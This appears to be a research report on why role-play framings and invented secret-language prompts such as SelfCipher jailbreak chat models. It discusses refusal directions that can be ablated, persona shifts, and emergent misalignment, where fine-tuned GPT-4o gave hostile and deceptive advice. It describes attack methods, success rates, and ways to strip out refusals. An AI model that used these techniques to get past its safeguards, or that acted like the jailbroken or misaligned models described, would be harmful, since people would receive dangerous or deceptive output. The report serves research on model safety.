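# Do role play and invented secret languages make language models unsafe by changing their persona?

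## What could explain a model dropping a refusal when only the framing changes?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking one token after another. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users as a helpful assistant would and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if the user asked directly.

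Obfuscation attacks are jailbreaks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it or writing it as computer code. Framing attacks leave the request readable but change its context by giving the model a role, placing the request in a story, or claiming that the model speaks a secret code. In one 2023 experiment, researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, that it spoke a cipher, although none of the text was encoded.

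Disguising a harmful request may work because the model doesn't recognize what is being requested. Framing attacks need a different explanation, because the harmful words are not disguised. A popular explanation is that the framing changes the model's persona, the character it is playing, from a careful assistant to someone with fewer scruples. Other explanations involve no change of character, and they lead to different expectations about what happens inside the model.

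### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress how demanding this is. To continue a story in which a woman asks a colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue and has the model write the assistant's lines. One early assistant of this kind used a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations.

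Post-training then adjusts the model so that the assistant's responses suit the developer better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods as further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chat model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The model learns to refuse at this stage, because training rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. Many developers now also use ratings from AI systems, though *Blind Compliance* (2026) argues that the newer methods still depend on the older collections of rated answers and share many of their flaws.

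The result is the helpful, harmless character that a chat model plays by default. It is called the Assistant in the literature and the assistant persona in this report.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined a jailbreak attack in a way that much later work builds on. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, then submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P. Wei and colleagues sorted the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not grade the answers for accuracy. Many later studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged harmful.

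P can be modified in many ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) had 48 students attack an Italian language model, collected 1,364 conversations and sorted the techniques into seven families by mechanism. Five kinds of modification matter for the question of personas.

Encoding and disguise covers ciphers, standard encodings such as Base64 (which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols), deliberate misspelling and splitting words into pieces. An assigned persona is a role for the model to play, often a criminal or an AI without rules. Giarrusso and colleagues group personas with fictional scenarios, where the request appears inside a story, a joke or an imagined situation. They put prompts that claim the model is running in a special unrestricted mode in a separate family. A claim that the model speaks a secret code is similar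 to these prompts because it also asserts something false about the model without changing the request.

Style or format rules restrict how the model may answer, leaving little room for a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies a very simple case, in which the model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Finally, unsafe demonstrations are example exchanges in the prompt in which an assistant answers harmful requests.

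A model can be vulnerable to one of these kinds and not to another. When Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful prompts in 2023, the best role-play prompt got answers to 75% of them from GPT-4 and to none from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Base64 worked about equally well on both models, at 34% and 38%. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the role-play prompt reached 97%, while Base64 reached 3%, mostly because that model could not read it. These models are long obsolete and the rates can't be applied to current ones, but the pattern is still informative. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless control request in that setting, but the training did not protect it against the encoded requests.

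All such comparisons are hard to interpret because popular role-play prompts seldom consist of a role alone. The ones in this test also included detailed instructions and rules about how the answer should begin, so we can't tell from their success rates how much the role itself contributed.

### Two senses of "persona"

"Persona" can mean a character visible in the text, as when the model gives its name as Darwin and denies all knowledge of DNA. It can also mean a state inside the model that would cause such behaviour, so that changing the state changes the behaviour. The two need not occur together. Saying that a role-play prompt changes the visible character only describes the output, so a change of persona can explain a jailbreak only if "persona" means the internal state.

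In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model internally represents as true. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas (ten named figures and five generic types) and measured its representation of various statements with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for known true and false statements. When the character was described in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the model stayed in character on every question about its identity, but its internal representation of truth changed little.

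Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the probe score of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger rise of 0.28, for falsehoods about historical evils, in models with emergent misalignment. Such models become malicious on unrelated topics after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Still, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher under role play than comparable ones the character would have rejected.

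In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) draw on results like these to distinguish personas from most roles. They reserve "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that can be recognized across conversations, and treat most roles as something shallower on top. On this usage, the assistant is a persona and Darwin is not. They also cite contrary evidence from Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's internal marker of true and false did change with the persona. Findings about truth don't settle the question of refusal, because a role could leave the model's picture of the facts intact and still stop it refusing.

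### Reading and changing a model's activations

Researchers need a way to measure a persona in the internal sense. As a model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers hypothesize that models represent many concepts as directions in this space, so that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

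The standard way to find a direction is the difference of means. Collect texts A that have some property and texts B that lack it, record the activations h(x) at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (4, 4) and (6, 2), which average to (5, 3). Two harmless requests give (0, 1) and (2, −1), which average to (1, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction r = (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.8, 0.6).

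Projection measures how far an activation points along the direction. It is the sum of the pairwise products of their entries. For the harmful request at (6, 2) this is 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.0, and for the harmless one at (2, −1) it is 1.0. The other two requests have projections of 5.6 and 0.6, so the projection separates the groups cleanly. Some papers instead report the cosine, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation and so runs from −1 to 1.

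A projection only reads the model. It may pick up something that merely accompanies a behaviour, so researchers also intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracts it:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

With α = 1, the harmless request at (2, −1) moves to (6, 2), the very point where one of the harmful requests sits. If the model bases its refusals on this direction, it should now refuse a harmless request. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

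$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Ablation changes the harmful request from (6, 2) to (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6). Its projection onto the direction is now zero, and the part at right angles to the direction is unchanged. If the behaviour disappears after ablation and appears after steering, the direction helps cause it.

The same method can find persona directions. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the mean across roles from the default assistant's activation. Projecting a model's current activations onto the resulting direction measures how assistant-like its state is.

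### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the tokens just after each instruction, which are the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. They chose these positions because the model has by then processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each layer and position, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that, on held-out examples, best removed refusal when ablated and produced it when added, with little other change to the model.

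Arditi and colleagues then tested both interventions on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

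Building the ablation into the model's weights raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7% to 79% on a standard set of harmful requests. General abilities hardly changed, and the largest Llama 3 model in the study scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. In the Llama 2 models, the effect depended on the default system prompt. The attack success rate for the 7B version was 80% without the prompt and only 23% with it. The system prompt could therefore still prevent harmful answers in these models after the direction was removed, which suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction.

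In their review of related work, Arditi and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social-engineering prompts work by modifying the assistant's persona. They add that, in preliminary experiments, their own method of removing refusals did not seem to change the model's personality in conversation or its behaviour outside refusal. If that holds up, a model can lose its refusals and otherwise keep the same character, so a lost refusal is poor evidence of a changed persona. This does not show that role-play prompts also leave the persona unchanged.

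Despite its name, the refusal direction may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Later work also found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals due to lack of ability, but steering with any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises other work that found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate harmfulness direction that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. For most purposes, "the refusal direction" is still a workable shorthand for one of the directions that control refusal.

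### Persona shift

The pseudonymous writer Janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) put forward an early form of the persona account, known as the simulator view. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, a pretrained model can produce a vast range of characters, and the prompt determines which of them appears. The characters are fleeting, and the model itself is not one of them. On this view, a role-play jailbreak works because the prompt leads the model to produce a different character.

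The weak point is that chat models do not slide into any character the prompt suggests with equal ease. Marks and colleagues account for this with the persona selection model, in which the assistant has a privileged place. A fuller text of the same post, *the persona selection model* on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, sets it out formally. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then counts as evidence: hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. What remains after post-training is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can shift it further. In the notation of probability theory,

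$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{context} \mid \text{persona}) \times P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose post-training leaves a weight of 99% on an Assistant that refuses harmful requests and 1% on one that complies. The context then contains five pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the Assistant complies. The odds of compliance go from 1 : 99 to 3⁵ : 99, or 243 : 99, so the complying Assistant now has about 71% of the weight. Marks and colleagues give this kind of explanation for prompts with a great many unsafe demonstrations, which they treat as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. A role or an invented code could also count as evidence, though we can't tell from the account in advance how strong it would be.

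Two other papers from 2026 lend the view some support. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* reports that models fine-tuned to have a malicious character comply far more often with jailbreaks that match that character. *Story Imprinting* finds that an assistant trained on stories takes on traits of the human characters who resemble it. Both studies involved changing the model's weights. They make it plausible that character and refusal are connected, but the dispute is over whether a prompt alone can produce a comparable change.

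Marks and colleagues do not claim to explain every jailbreak. Automated search has found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply when appended to a request, and these strings seem unlikely to give the model any information about the Assistant's character. They think the strings exploit bugs in the model, which still plays the Assistant, but badly. They also leave open how complete their account is. Their position is reasonable, but if it is right, we cannot tell from a jailbreak's success alone whether it shifted the persona or exploited a bug.

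### Two failures of safety training

Wei and colleagues start from the training process and have no need of characters. They propose two failure modes.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. A model can learn from web text to follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64. As a result, it understands such a request but doesn't refuse it. This explains why GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64, was safe from an attack that worked on the stronger GPT-4.

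Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe all at once. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the predecessor whose method GPT-4 builds on. It rewards good answers, but it also penalizes departing from the pretrained model and rewards predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore trades off against other goals even during safety training. A prompt can exploit this by creating a situation where the model can refuse only by disobeying harmless-looking instructions or producing very improbable text.

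GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful prompts when given rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal. In a control that replaced these rules with their opposites, it answered none. So the content of the rules mattered, and the presence of a list of rules did not explain the effect by itself.

Wei and colleagues classify role play as a case of competing objectives. They think the best-known role-play prompt works because it gives dense instructions on how to play the character and specifies how the answer should start. *Blind Compliance* similarly describes a clash between the model's safety objectives and its tendency to put the user's instructions first. On this view, the character is just another output the model is instructed to produce.

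Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private, Wei and colleagues could confirm this only indirectly, from the models' behaviour. Competing objectives is also a rather loose explanation. Whenever a model complies, one can say that instruction following won, so the claim is informative only with controls like the inverted rules. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair of explanations a prominent hypothesis, but noted that the specific reasons for many failures remained poorly understood.

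### Imitation of the prompt

A pretrained model continues patterns. Given a list of English words with French translations, it will translate the next word, but we wouldn't say its persona has changed. The same could be true of unsafe demonstrations. If the prompt contains several exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, the most likely continuation is another answer. Marks and colleagues describe a related view, as a rival to their own, that AI assistants are "shallow, rigid systems that narrowly pattern-match user inputs to training data".

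A single compliant opening can lead a model to imitate compliance, even without a set of examples. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful prompts when told to begin with a cheerfully compliant sentence, compared with 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. They explain that refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model's training to predict text makes a refusal less likely. Marks and colleagues discuss the same kind of case and say the model infers from the compliant opening that the Assistant is most likely complying.

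Both explanations predict the same next sentence, so a test has to examine the model's behavior more broadly. If the model is only continuing a pattern, the effect should stay close to what the prompt demonstrates. A change in the Assistant's character should also affect topics the examples don't cover, such as its advice on money or its opinions about people. The distinction also matters for secret-code prompts, because a prompt that includes sample exchanges along with the story about a code may work because of the samples.

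### A weakened refusal signal

The last possible explanation is that a prompt succeeds when, and because, it lowers the activation along the refusal direction, by whatever means. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a framing moves a harmful request from (6, 2) to (3, −2). Its projection onto the refusal direction falls from 6.0 to 1.2, close to the values of the harmless requests, and the model answers.

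Arditi and colleagues observed something like this for one gibberish suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the instructions alone and with the random suffixes, but with the effective suffix its activity dropped to about the level of harmless requests. They also found a plausible cause. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the instruction. The suffix shifted their attention from the instruction to itself. This shows that a suffix can suppress the refusal direction, but a single suffix on a single model is little evidence of how common this is.

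A weakened refusal signal could explain the change, but this explanation is compatible with nearly any account of what weakened the signal. That makes it easy to confirm, but by itself it is little evidence about personas. It could also be wrong, because the signal might be as strong as ever while something later in the computation keeps it from affecting the answer.

### What each explanation predicts

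Two test cases distinguish the accounts better than most. In one, a plain-text request comes with a claim that the model speaks a secret language. In the other, the request is written in a real encoding that the model can read. The entries in the table below are inferences from the accounts as their proponents state them. The last three columns describe the model's activations when an attack succeeds.

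| Explanation | Plain request framed as a secret language | Truly encoded request | Persona direction | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona shift | Works if the framing suggests a character who would answer; other behaviour changes too | Works only if the encoding also suggests a different character | Moves away from the assistant before the answer starts | Can stay high, since a character may see the harm and help anyway | Low, or active without effect |
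| Mismatched generalization | Should fail, unless the strange instructions themselves lie outside safety training | Works | No change needed | Low, if the model does not register the harm in this form | Low |
| Competing objectives | Works if the instructions weigh heavily enough against refusing | The encoding adds nothing by itself | No change needed | High | Active but outweighed, or lowered |
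| Imitation | Works if the prompt includes unsafe demonstrations; the story about a code adds little | Works if the prompt includes unsafe demonstrations | No lasting change beyond the pattern shown | High | Low once the pattern of answering takes hold |
| Weakened refusal signal | Works if the signal drops | Works if the signal drops | No prediction | No prediction | Low; restoring it brings refusal back |

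Several rows can be true of the same prompt. Competing objectives is a claim about training, and a persona shift could be the form the conflict takes inside the model. A persona shift might itself weaken refusal. In the two-dimensional example, each step along (1, 0) raises the projection on the refusal direction by 0.8, and each step back lowers it by 0.8. Likewise, a shift along any persona direction that is not at right angles to the refusal direction would change the projection on it. Two directions at right angles could still interact through later layers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. They changed the activations directly, without a role-play prompt. The result shows that a push along a persona direction can suppress refusal in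 that model, but not whether a prompt that assigns a role pushes in the same direction or strongly enough.

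## What happens when a model is told it speaks a secret code but the text stays plain?

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known test of an invented code. The researchers set out to study real ciphers, which they expected to exploit mismatched generalization because developers do most safety training in ordinary language. They also tried telling the model it was using a secret code while leaving the text plain, and this worked about as well as the real ciphers.

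### CipherChat and SelfCipher

The researchers' method, CipherChat, places a three-part system prompt before the request. The first part, the role text, tells the model that it is an expert in a named cipher and that the conversation will be in that cipher. The second part explains the cipher, and the third gives three unsafe demonstrations with answers written by human annotators. The researchers encoded the demonstrations and the request, and a simple program decoded the model's reply.

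SelfCipher keeps CipherChat's role text and demonstrations but uses no cipher. The role text refers to a code without defining it, and everything else, including the model's reply, is in ordinary English or Chinese. Yuan and colleagues hoped the prompt would call up a cipher internal to the model, hence the name. Unlike CipherChat with a real cipher, which is an obfuscation attack, SelfCipher is a framing attack, but its unsafe demonstrations make it harder to draw conclusions about the framing.

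The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 queries in each of 11 domains, such as crime, privacy and insults. They took the queries from a Chinese safety benchmark and also translated them into English. They used GPT-4 to label each reply as safe or unsafe. On a sample from the crime domain, its labels matched those of human annotators 96.3% of the time on average.

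The share of unsafe replies measures nearly the same thing as an attack success rate in the crime domain, but less so in other domains. For example, one question in another domain is whether using a phone for a long time harms the eyes. There is no reason to refuse it, so an unsafe reply is a hostile or misleading one. The detailed results below all come from the crime domain.

GPT-4 gave no unsafe replies to the plain English queries. Its replies were unsafe 55.3% of the time in Morse code, 68.3% in ASCII (which writes each letter as a number), 73.4% in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet) and 70.9% with SelfCipher.

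GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies to 38.2% of the queries with SelfCipher. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to GPT-4's better understanding of instructions. With real ciphers, the ability to read the cipher also matters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no valid replies in Morse or Caesar. Reading ability cannot explain the gap on SelfCipher, because both models read plain English easily.

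### Which part of the prompt mattered

Yuan and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's replies to the English crime queries that were unsafe. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid replies.

| Prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role text and unsafe demonstrations | 55.3 | 73.4 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
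| Without the role text | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.8 | 1.0 |
| Without demonstrations | – | – | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| With safe demonstrations instead | 39.7 | 25.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For SelfCipher, removing the role text leaves plain queries preceded by unsafe demonstrations, and GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to only 1.0% of them. The role text without demonstrations produced 3.0%, and the plain query with neither part produced 0%. If the two parts had simply added their separate effects, the full prompt would have reached 4.0%. The difference between that and the observed rate is the interaction:

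$$70.9 - 1.0 - 3.0 + 0 = 66.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Nearly all of the effect therefore appeared only when the prompt contained both the role and the examples, so it can't be meaningfully divided between them. The same calculation gives 48.3 points for GPT-4 in Chinese, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it gives 22.1 in English and 23.7 in Chinese.

A large interaction in percentage points does not prove that the parts work through a special joint mechanism. Suppose that each part multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by a fixed factor, as independent pieces of evidence do in the persona selection model. The reported rates correspond to odds of about 2 : 197 with demonstrations alone, 6 : 193 with the role text alone and 141 : 58 with both. Multiplication alone would account for these figures if the odds with neither part were

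$$\frac{(2/197) \times (6/193)}{141/58} \approx 0.00013$$

or about 1 in 7,700. GPT-4 gave no unsafe replies to 199 plain queries. That is what one would expect at a rate of 1 in 7,700, but it would also be unsurprising at 1 in 500. At 1 in 500, multiplication would predict only about 14% for the full prompt, and much of the interaction would remain unexplained. So neither part was enough for GPT-4, but we can't tell whether each changed how the other worked or whether both pushed in the same direction until the model gave way.

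The content of the demonstrations mattered too. When the researchers replaced them with harmless exchanges, the rate was 1.0%, slightly below the rate with no demonstrations. Examples that only showed GPT-4 how to hold the conversation did not make it unsafe.

In English, the real ciphers depended less on the role text than SelfCipher did. Without the role text, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to more than half of the encoded queries. Morse and Caesar also produced a substantial rate of unsafe replies when the demonstrations were safe, so the encoding must have contributed something that SelfCipher lacks. ASCII needed unsafe demonstrations but not the role text. In Chinese, this difference between real ciphers and SelfCipher disappeared. Without the role text, the unsafe rate fell from 46.2% to 2.5% for UTF and from 10.7% to zero for Unicode.

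### Naming English instead of a code

In the most informative test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the name of the code in the SelfCipher prompt with the name of the language actually in use, and kept everything else, including the unsafe demonstrations. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses dropped from 70.9% to 1.0% in English and from 53.3% to 9.6% in Chinese.

The model still had an expert role after this change. In English, the result was the same as with no role text, so the expert role had no measurable effect. In Chinese, the result was 9.6%, well above the 0.5% that GPT-4 reached on demonstrations alone, so the remaining role text had some effect, though far less than mentioning a code did.

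The test resembles the inverted rules that Wei and colleagues used as a control. The test kept the number and form of the instructions nearly constant, so a heavy load of instructions alone cannot explain the unsafe replies. Competing objectives could still explain them, because an instruction to speak an undefined code may conflict more with the model's other training than an instruction to speak English, which asks for nothing unusual.

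Changing the name also made the role text true, made the conversation ordinary, and removed any suggestion of secrecy, all at once. Tests in the paper's appendix help a little to separate these changes. The researchers replaced the code's name with a meaningless word, and then with a phrase for a made-up language, and GPT-4 answered a harmful question both times. When they used a phrase for human language, it refused. A meaningless word has no associations with spies or criminals, so this suggests that claiming to use something other than ordinary language mattered more than hinting at secrecy. But the appendix reports only one question for each wording, from what the researchers call preliminary experiments.

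### Does the model have a cipher of its own?

Yuan and colleagues proposed that language models have a "secret cipher" that SelfCipher brings out. They modelled the idea on *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models* (Wang, Shi and Zhang, 2023), which studied five earlier models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT. Wang, Shi and Zhang used an automatic search, guided by the models' gradients, to find absurd inputs that the models treated as meaningful. These models are much smaller than GPT-4, and the researchers had fine-tuned them for standard language tasks.

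According to Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language*, the researchers Daras and Dimakis similarly argued that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had a hidden vocabulary, because some nonsense prompts consistently produced images of particular things. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) later built on such findings to argue that a language model trained on English also learns a language that no human learner would acquire.

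*À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) reports that large models can understand some carefully constructed gibberish. It suggests that they remove filler characters and undo simple letter substitutions, but calls this explanation "pure speculation". Even if correct, the explanation would not apply to SelfCipher, where both the query and the harmful reply are ordinary sentences.

Yuan and colleagues' best evidence for a secret cipher is a separate demonstration in which GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt, answered strings of jumbled letters, digits or punctuation with similar strings. Without the prompt, it declined to respond. They did not show that the strings meant anything, and a model told to converse in code can produce code-like text without encoding a message.

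A proper test would need a way to decode the output. *Rashid* (2026) shows how this could work, although it studies language learning, not safety. It creates unseen languages by applying a random letter substitution to existing ones, gives each an invented name and supplies the model with materials such as a word list. The substitution is reversible, so the researchers can recover the meaning of what the model writes. They also check that the model cannot simply undo the cipher. SelfCipher has no equivalent steps.

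Another result from Yuan and colleagues fits poorly with the idea of a hidden cipher. When they invented a real cipher by mapping the letters of the alphabet at random, the models could not use it even after more than ten demonstrations. The researchers infer that models rely on ciphers they saw in pretraining and develop their own from those, but this failure doesn't directly support the claim that models develop their own.

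GPT-4 also attempted 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. It completed 99% of them successfully with SelfCipher, compared with 84% in the Caesar cipher. Unlike SelfCipher, a real cipher made the tasks harder. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 was reading and writing English throughout, and there is no good reason to think it used an internal cipher.

### Is safety training tied to ordinary language?

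Yuan and colleagues also suggest that, because safety training takes place mostly in natural language, an explicit instruction to communicate in something else can bypass it. This more ordinary explanation fits the drop to 1.0% when the prompt named English, and the few results with other names.

This explanation is stranger than ordinary mismatched generalization, in which the text itself differs from the text used in safety training, as with Base64 or Morse. With SelfCipher, the harmful query has the same form as queries that GPT-4 had learned to refuse, and only the description of the conversation is unfamiliar. The explanation works only if refusal depends on what sort of conversation the model represents itself as having, and not just on the words of the request. That is possible, but these experiments do not test it separately.

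The result without demonstrations also shows that the explanation is incomplete. If mentioning a code had switched off safety training, the role text should have been enough to produce unsafe replies, but it produced them only 3.0% of the time. Perhaps an unfamiliar setting leaves the model's behavior less settled, and the unsafe demonstrations then determine how it replies. This would explain why both the role text and the unsafe demonstrations were necessary, and why safe demonstrations kept GPT-4 safe. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and a test would have to vary how unfamiliar the setting is while keeping the demonstrations fixed.

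Imitation alone does not explain why the role text mattered. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) describes SelfCipher as similar to a few-shot jailbreak, which relies on a few examples in the prompt. But the same three examples had almost no effect on GPT-4 without the role text. If the model was imitating them, something in the role text must have made it more likely to do so.

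### Did the role change the persona?

The role in SelfCipher is an unlikely source of bad behaviour. The model is told it is an expert in codes, which doesn't imply a willingness to help with crime. The usual role-play jailbreak instead casts the model as a criminal or a machine without rules. If a malicious persona did appear in SelfCipher, it more plausibly came from the demonstrations.

The results rule out a simple version of the persona account, in which any assigned role replaces the assistant and removes its refusals, because GPT-4 remained safe when it had an expert role and the prompt named English. They don't rule out a version in which the whole prompt shifts the model's estimate of which character is speaking. On that account, the claim about a code might suggest an unusual assistant, and the unsafe demonstrations would suggest that this assistant answers anything. The odds calculation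 shows that the figures could fit this account, but it would also fit many other processes in which two influences combine.

The sample replies look like the work of a different character. When a user had lost all hope, GPT-4 normally responded with sympathy and suggested talking to someone, but with SelfCipher it agreed that the user's life was meaningless. It also mocked the person who asked about phones and eyesight, and when a user insulted programmers, it answered as a programmer and accepted the insult. Close to 100% of replies were unsafe in the domains for insults, unfairness and mental health.

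But the demonstrations came from the same domain as the query, so the model may have copied a hostile manner directly from them. To show that the persona had changed, a study would need to use examples from one domain and a query from another. If the model saw examples about crime and then responded cruelly to a message about despair, the examples would have affected more than the kind of exchange they showed. The closest test in the study used the crime prompt on everyday tasks, but the researchers graded those replies for relevance and accuracy, not tone, so a cruel reply could still have passed.

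Yuan and colleagues also recorded only the models' replies, not their activations, so we don't know whether the prompt moved GPT-4 along a persona direction or made its refusal direction less active. We also don't know whether GPT-4 still represented the requests as harmful when it answered them. Outsiders can't measure GPT-4's activations, but Yuan and colleagues could have measured those of Falcon and Llama 2, two open model families in the study.

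### Other models and later tests

The effect varied widely among the other models of 2023. Yuan and colleagues tested SelfCipher on each model with 50 English queries about crime. The rate of unsafe replies was 70% for Falcon-Chat 180B, 6% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 2% for OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Among the Llama 2 chat models, it was 16% for the 7B version, 24% for the 13B and 0% for the 70B.

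These differences are hard to interpret. The study reports no rate for plain queries on these models, so Falcon may have answered many of them without any mention of a code. The researchers ran the largest Llama model through a public demo and suspect that a safety prompt in the demo protected it. This is plausible because Llama 2's default system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers even after Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction. Still, Claude 2 gave a valid reply to every query and only three of its replies were unsafe, so mentioning a code did not defeat safety training in general, even in 2023.

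Other researchers reproduced the basic effect on GPT-4. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* reports a 52% success rate for SelfCipher on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. The Caesar cipher reached 56% and Morse 30%. ASCII, which had produced 68.3% unsafe replies in the original study, failed every time. The two studies used different requests, so their exact rates are not directly comparable, but SelfCipher clearly did not depend on one benchmark.

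Nobody appears to have used a model from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the experiments that removed parts of the prompt or changed the name. Recent benchmarks often include CipherChat, but they use the name for several different tests. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) uses it to mean the Caesar cipher. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of AI tutors, uses Base64 for its cipher attack.

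*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists CipherChat among encoding attacks and gives one success rate per model, with no separate figure for SelfCipher. The rates range from 0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.2 at 14.5% and GPT-5.1 at 64.0%. Some models released long after GPT-4 were still vulnerable to some form of the attack, but these rates cannot show whether an invented code would work on them.

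Even results for the same model disagree. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 32.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gave that model an average safety score of 98.5 out of 100 across three jailbreak tests. One of the three is based on CipherChat, and the model must have scored at least 95 on it to reach that average. The two benchmarks use different requests and judges, and neither tests the claim about a code separately from the examples that accompany it.

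## Do ordinary models contain an unsafe persona that a prompt can call up?

The SelfCipher experiment examined only GPT-4's replies. OpenAI can also read its models' activations, and in 2025 a team there reported that GPT-4o, a later model, contains a feature for what they called a "toxic persona". If ordinary chat models already contain a malicious persona, a role-play prompt only has to activate it, and the persona account of jailbreaks becomes much more plausible. But the evidence for such a persona first came from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged.

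### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. On questions that had nothing to do with code, the model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the discovery was an accident: Betley was preparing the model for an unrelated experiment when he asked it about its own alignment, and it described itself as misaligned.

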